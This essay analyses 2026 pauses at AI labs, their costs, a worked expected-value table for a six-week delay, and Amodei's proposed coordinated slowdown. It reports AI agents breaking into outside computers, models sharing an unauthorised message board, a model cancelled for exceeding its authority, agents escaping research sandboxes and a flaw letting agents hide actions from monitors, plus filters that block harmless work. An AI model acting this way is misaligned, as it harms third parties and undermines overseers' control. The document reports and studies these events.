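In 2023, when companies had little to go on except predictions of catastrophe, none of them halted anything. In 2026, OpenAI halted work within days of discovering that its agents had broken into someone else's computers. A carmaker would also stop testing if it learned that its test vehicles were leaving the track, whatever its views on catastrophe. This is strong evidence that most of the recent pauses were responses to harm that had already occurred.

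The case is less clear for OpenAI's August pause because the company gave a second reason, early evidence that Astra might reach the "Critical" hacking level in its safety framework. It slowed Astra's release for that reason, although the model had no part in the break-in. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that this might be the first time a leading laboratory had slowed one of its own models because of its hacking ability. People who worry about AI escaping control also see the break-ins as small examples of what they fear, and their warnings, which companies had been reading for years, may have made managers quicker to stop.

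Anthropic's November delay is the clearest example of a pause motivated by fear of catastrophe, though Amodei stressed that no incident, or credible concern about one, had prompted it. Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make later models more capable. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) connects this rule directly to fear of losing control. The rule is an early attempt to limit the speed of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves without human guidance.

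Anthropic had pledged to stop training if a model's abilities exceeded what its safeguards could handle, but it withdrew the pledge in February 2026, reasoning that if a careful developer stopped alone, less careful ones would set the pace of AI development. Nine months later, it delayed a model by six weeks anyway. The delay shows that a company can pause without a binding commitment, but also that in that case its managers alone decide when and for how long.

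### What the companies lost

Delayed releases are the easiest effect to see. OpenAI had meant to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October, and GPT-6.2 Astra arrived between 17 and 47 days after that launch would have happened, depending on the planned date. OpenAI kept selling GPT-6 Astra, so the delay cost it only the extra sales that a better model would have attracted. The company also delayed parts of GPT-6 Astra's release by some weeks before September, but didn't say exactly how long.

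Nobody has published figures for the lost revenue. Anthropic's customers could use its older models during the 18 days without Fable 5, and the number who moved to a competitor is not public. Investors do not appear to have been deterred. Anthropic's stock market debut on November 19 raised $81 billion, the most in history, when its next model was already on hold. The share price dipped below the $83 offer price the following week, according to UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026), but Amodei had not yet announced the delay, so the announcement cannot have caused the dip. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. OpenAI had put off its listing until 2027, possibly for reasons unrelated to safety.

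Some burdens will continue long after the pauses. OpenAI now uses automated monitors to watch its models' training and tests, and it estimates that they add about 20% to the computing power this work needs, although the share varies widely. Safeguards also affect ordinary users. Anthropic's new filter on Fable 5 blocks more harmless coding requests, and OpenAI warned that Astra's monitors would sometimes stop legitimate work, including tasks unrelated to security.

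Anthropic has also moved dozens of engineers from making models more capable to working on safety, security and monitoring, and more than 100 other employees are following, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) thought the transfers made the announcement much more than a delay. They could slow Anthropic for longer than the six weeks, unless the safety work also makes the models more useful, for example by making them follow instructions better.

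The effect on capability is hard to find in the results so far. GPT-6.2 Astra beat its predecessor by 5.2% on Agents' Last Exam, a test of long professional tasks, at less than a third of the cost, according to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026). It also beat Claude Fable 5.2 by 5.5%. It is the first model OpenAI has released to the public with a "high" rating for its ability to speed up AI development. Two pauses and a cancelled model did not drop OpenAI behind Anthropic, at least on this test, but we can't tell from these results how good the model would have been without the lost weeks.

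Rivals have gained some time on Anthropic but no visible advantage yet. Amodei wrote that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Six weeks would use up nearly half of a three-month lead, and between an eighth and a quarter of a lead of 6 to 12 months over Chinese models. Anthropic should lose less than that, because it is continuing smaller experiments that will let it recover part of the time. UNN reports that Anthropic has also delayed the full internal use of one frontier model and held back new public releases, so the six weeks may not be the only loss.

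These losses should be weighed against the repairs that companies made. Anthropic fixed more than 18,000 vulnerabilities in its own systems. OpenAI used its September pause to set teams of agents to break out of its research environments, and they succeeded by using previously unknown flaws. One was in Brotli, a data compression tool that much of the web relies on, and its maintainers have since released a fix, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Outside reviewers from METR and Redwood Research had separately found a weakness that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI told the reviewers it had patched the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but they had not checked.

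It is less certain that the models themselves behave better. In a simulation based on the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI found that its older GPT-5.6 Sol attacked the surrounding systems in 56% of tests when safeguards were off, while Astra never did. But OpenAI attributes the improvement to several long-running projects, so the two-week pause explains at most part of it. Weeks later the company had to cancel Astra's successor because the model exceeded its authority.

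The 2026 pauses are a small test of Belrose's predictions. Anthropic's halt to outside hacking tests fits her first prediction, because for several weeks evaluators learned less about what its models could do. OpenAI reduced the same problem by moving safety research into its secured environments ahead of other work. The smaller experiments Anthropic is running during its delay could produce a mild version of the jump she described, if the company applies several months of findings to one large run in January. Nobody has reported research moving underground or abroad because of the pauses. The pauses were all too short and too partial to show much about the effects of a six-month halt across the industry.

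### Pricing a six-week delay

An example with invented numbers can show what a company or government would have to believe for a delay to be worthwhile. Suppose a new model would bring in $10 billion a year in sales, and its developer holds it back for six weeks of extra testing. The delay postpones about $1.15 billion in sales (6/52 of the yearly total). Suppose also that the model might cause a disaster costing $1 trillion, and that the testing makes one less likely.

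The expected benefit is $1 trillion multiplied by the fall in probability. It exceeds the $1.15 billion cost of the delay if testing lowers the probability by more than about 0.12 percentage points, for example from 1% to below 0.88%.

The answer changes a great deal with what the cost includes.

| What the delay costs | Total | Fall in probability needed |
|---|---|---|
| Six weeks of sales, lost for good | $1.15 billion | 0.12 points |
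| A full year's sales, all received six weeks late, at 10% interest | $0.12 billion | 0.012 points |
| Lost benefit to users, if the model is worth five times what they pay | $5.8 billion | 0.58 points |
| Lost sales, plus 10,000 lives a year that the model would save, at $10 million each | $12.7 billion | 1.3 points |

In the second row, the company's next model also slips by six weeks, so the first model still earns its full $10 billion and the company loses only the interest. The last row puts numbers on Andreessen's argument. If a model would save 10,000 lives a year, a six-week delay means about 1,150 deaths. For the delay to cause that many deaths, the model would have to start saving lives on the day of its release, and older models would have to be unable to save the same people. New drugs take years to pass clinical trials, and hospitals adopt software slowly, so the true figure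 for most models is probably far lower. It could be high for a model that speeds up medical research in general.

The $1 trillion also leaves out deaths. If the disaster killed a million people, valued at the same $10 million each, its cost would rise to $11 trillion. The reduction in probability needed in the last row would then drop back to about 0.12 points.

The probability is the least reliable part of the calculation. Somebody who thinks the model has a 0.05% chance of causing the disaster must reject the delay in the first row, because testing can't cut a 0.05% risk by 0.12 percentage points. Somebody who puts the chance at 5% will accept the delay if testing removes a fortieth of the risk. Forecasters disagree by more than this, and Narayanan and Kapoor would reject the calculation for that reason. But companies still have to choose whether to delay, and one that releases on schedule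 is assuming, without stating it, that the probability is low.

The delay may also raise the chance of disaster if the six weeks let a less careful developer reach the same ability first. Amodei's estimate of how closely companies follow one another suggests this is a real possibility, and it is the main reason he wants competitors to slow down too.

Estimating the cost of breaches that have already happened takes less guesswork. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. If each spent $10 million on the consequences, the total would be about $1 billion, close to the cost of the delay in the first row. If each spent $100,000, the total would be about $10 million, and preventing a repeat would not justify six weeks of lost sales unless the next breach might be much worse. Companies could replace these invented figures by publishing what the incidents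 cost their victims.

Other effects may never be measured in money. Nobody can count the discoveries researchers would have made with a model they did not have, or identify a disaster that testing prevented. A company might also gain customers by looking careful, or lose researchers who would rather work at a company that moves faster.

### Amodei's proposal to slow down together

The idea of a coordinated slowdown was already circulating in August. Zvi Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier* describes a letter asking the industry to prepare for one, and reports that many people became more alarmed when they learned that OpenAI had trained models for months while the models shared an unauthorised message board. On September 12 Amodei proposed a joint slowdown in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Anthropic committed to admitting outside evaluators whatever its competitors did, and Altman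 promised that OpenAI would admit them too. The companies would need the government's help to coordinate within antitrust law, and Amodei also wanted governments to cooperate internationally.

He did not ask for a halt, and in his November essay he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, quotes his reasons: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the technology has great benefits, and he believes people can build it safely. He wants governments to be able to block models that reach a set level of capability without matching improvements in safety. Companies would assess the risks before each training run, before using a model internally, and before selling it. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, answered the same day by proposing adjustable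 limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence.

David Sacks's charge that a joint slowdown would be a cartel has some merit. A slowdown would preserve the current ranking of companies, and those proposing it are near the top. A company that has just raised $81 billion can also wait more easily than a rival that needs a new product to attract its next investors. Government mediation would address the legal problem but leave the benefit to incumbents. A rule that restricted only models above a very high level of capability would do more to reduce that benefit, because smaller developers would be free to catch up.

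Trump objects that America must stay ahead. He told reporters in September that people who wanted the country to start "putting on brakes" were trying to stop its progress because it was leading China. Amodei shares the concern about China, so he combines his proposal with tighter chip controls. But a slowdown that excluded Chinese developers would still shorten the American lead.

Advocates of a longer pause can object that Amodei is asking for too little, and his own figures support them. He recommends waiting 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones, but Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait. If a company finished such a model every 120 days, its researchers would have to rely on the previous model about 12% of the time under Anthropic's rule and 50% to 75% of the time under Amodei's recommendation. The 14-day wait would barely slow a company, especially if its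 staff used the time to plan the next experiments. UNN attributes the gap to pressure from investors and competitors. Amodei has said that the period may grow.

A voluntary slowdown also lasts only as long as each company wants it to, and Amodei concedes that only legislation would make every company comply. METR agreed in October to evaluate Anthropic's models and safety practices, but no American statute requires Anthropic to wait for METR's approval before starting the postponed training run in January.
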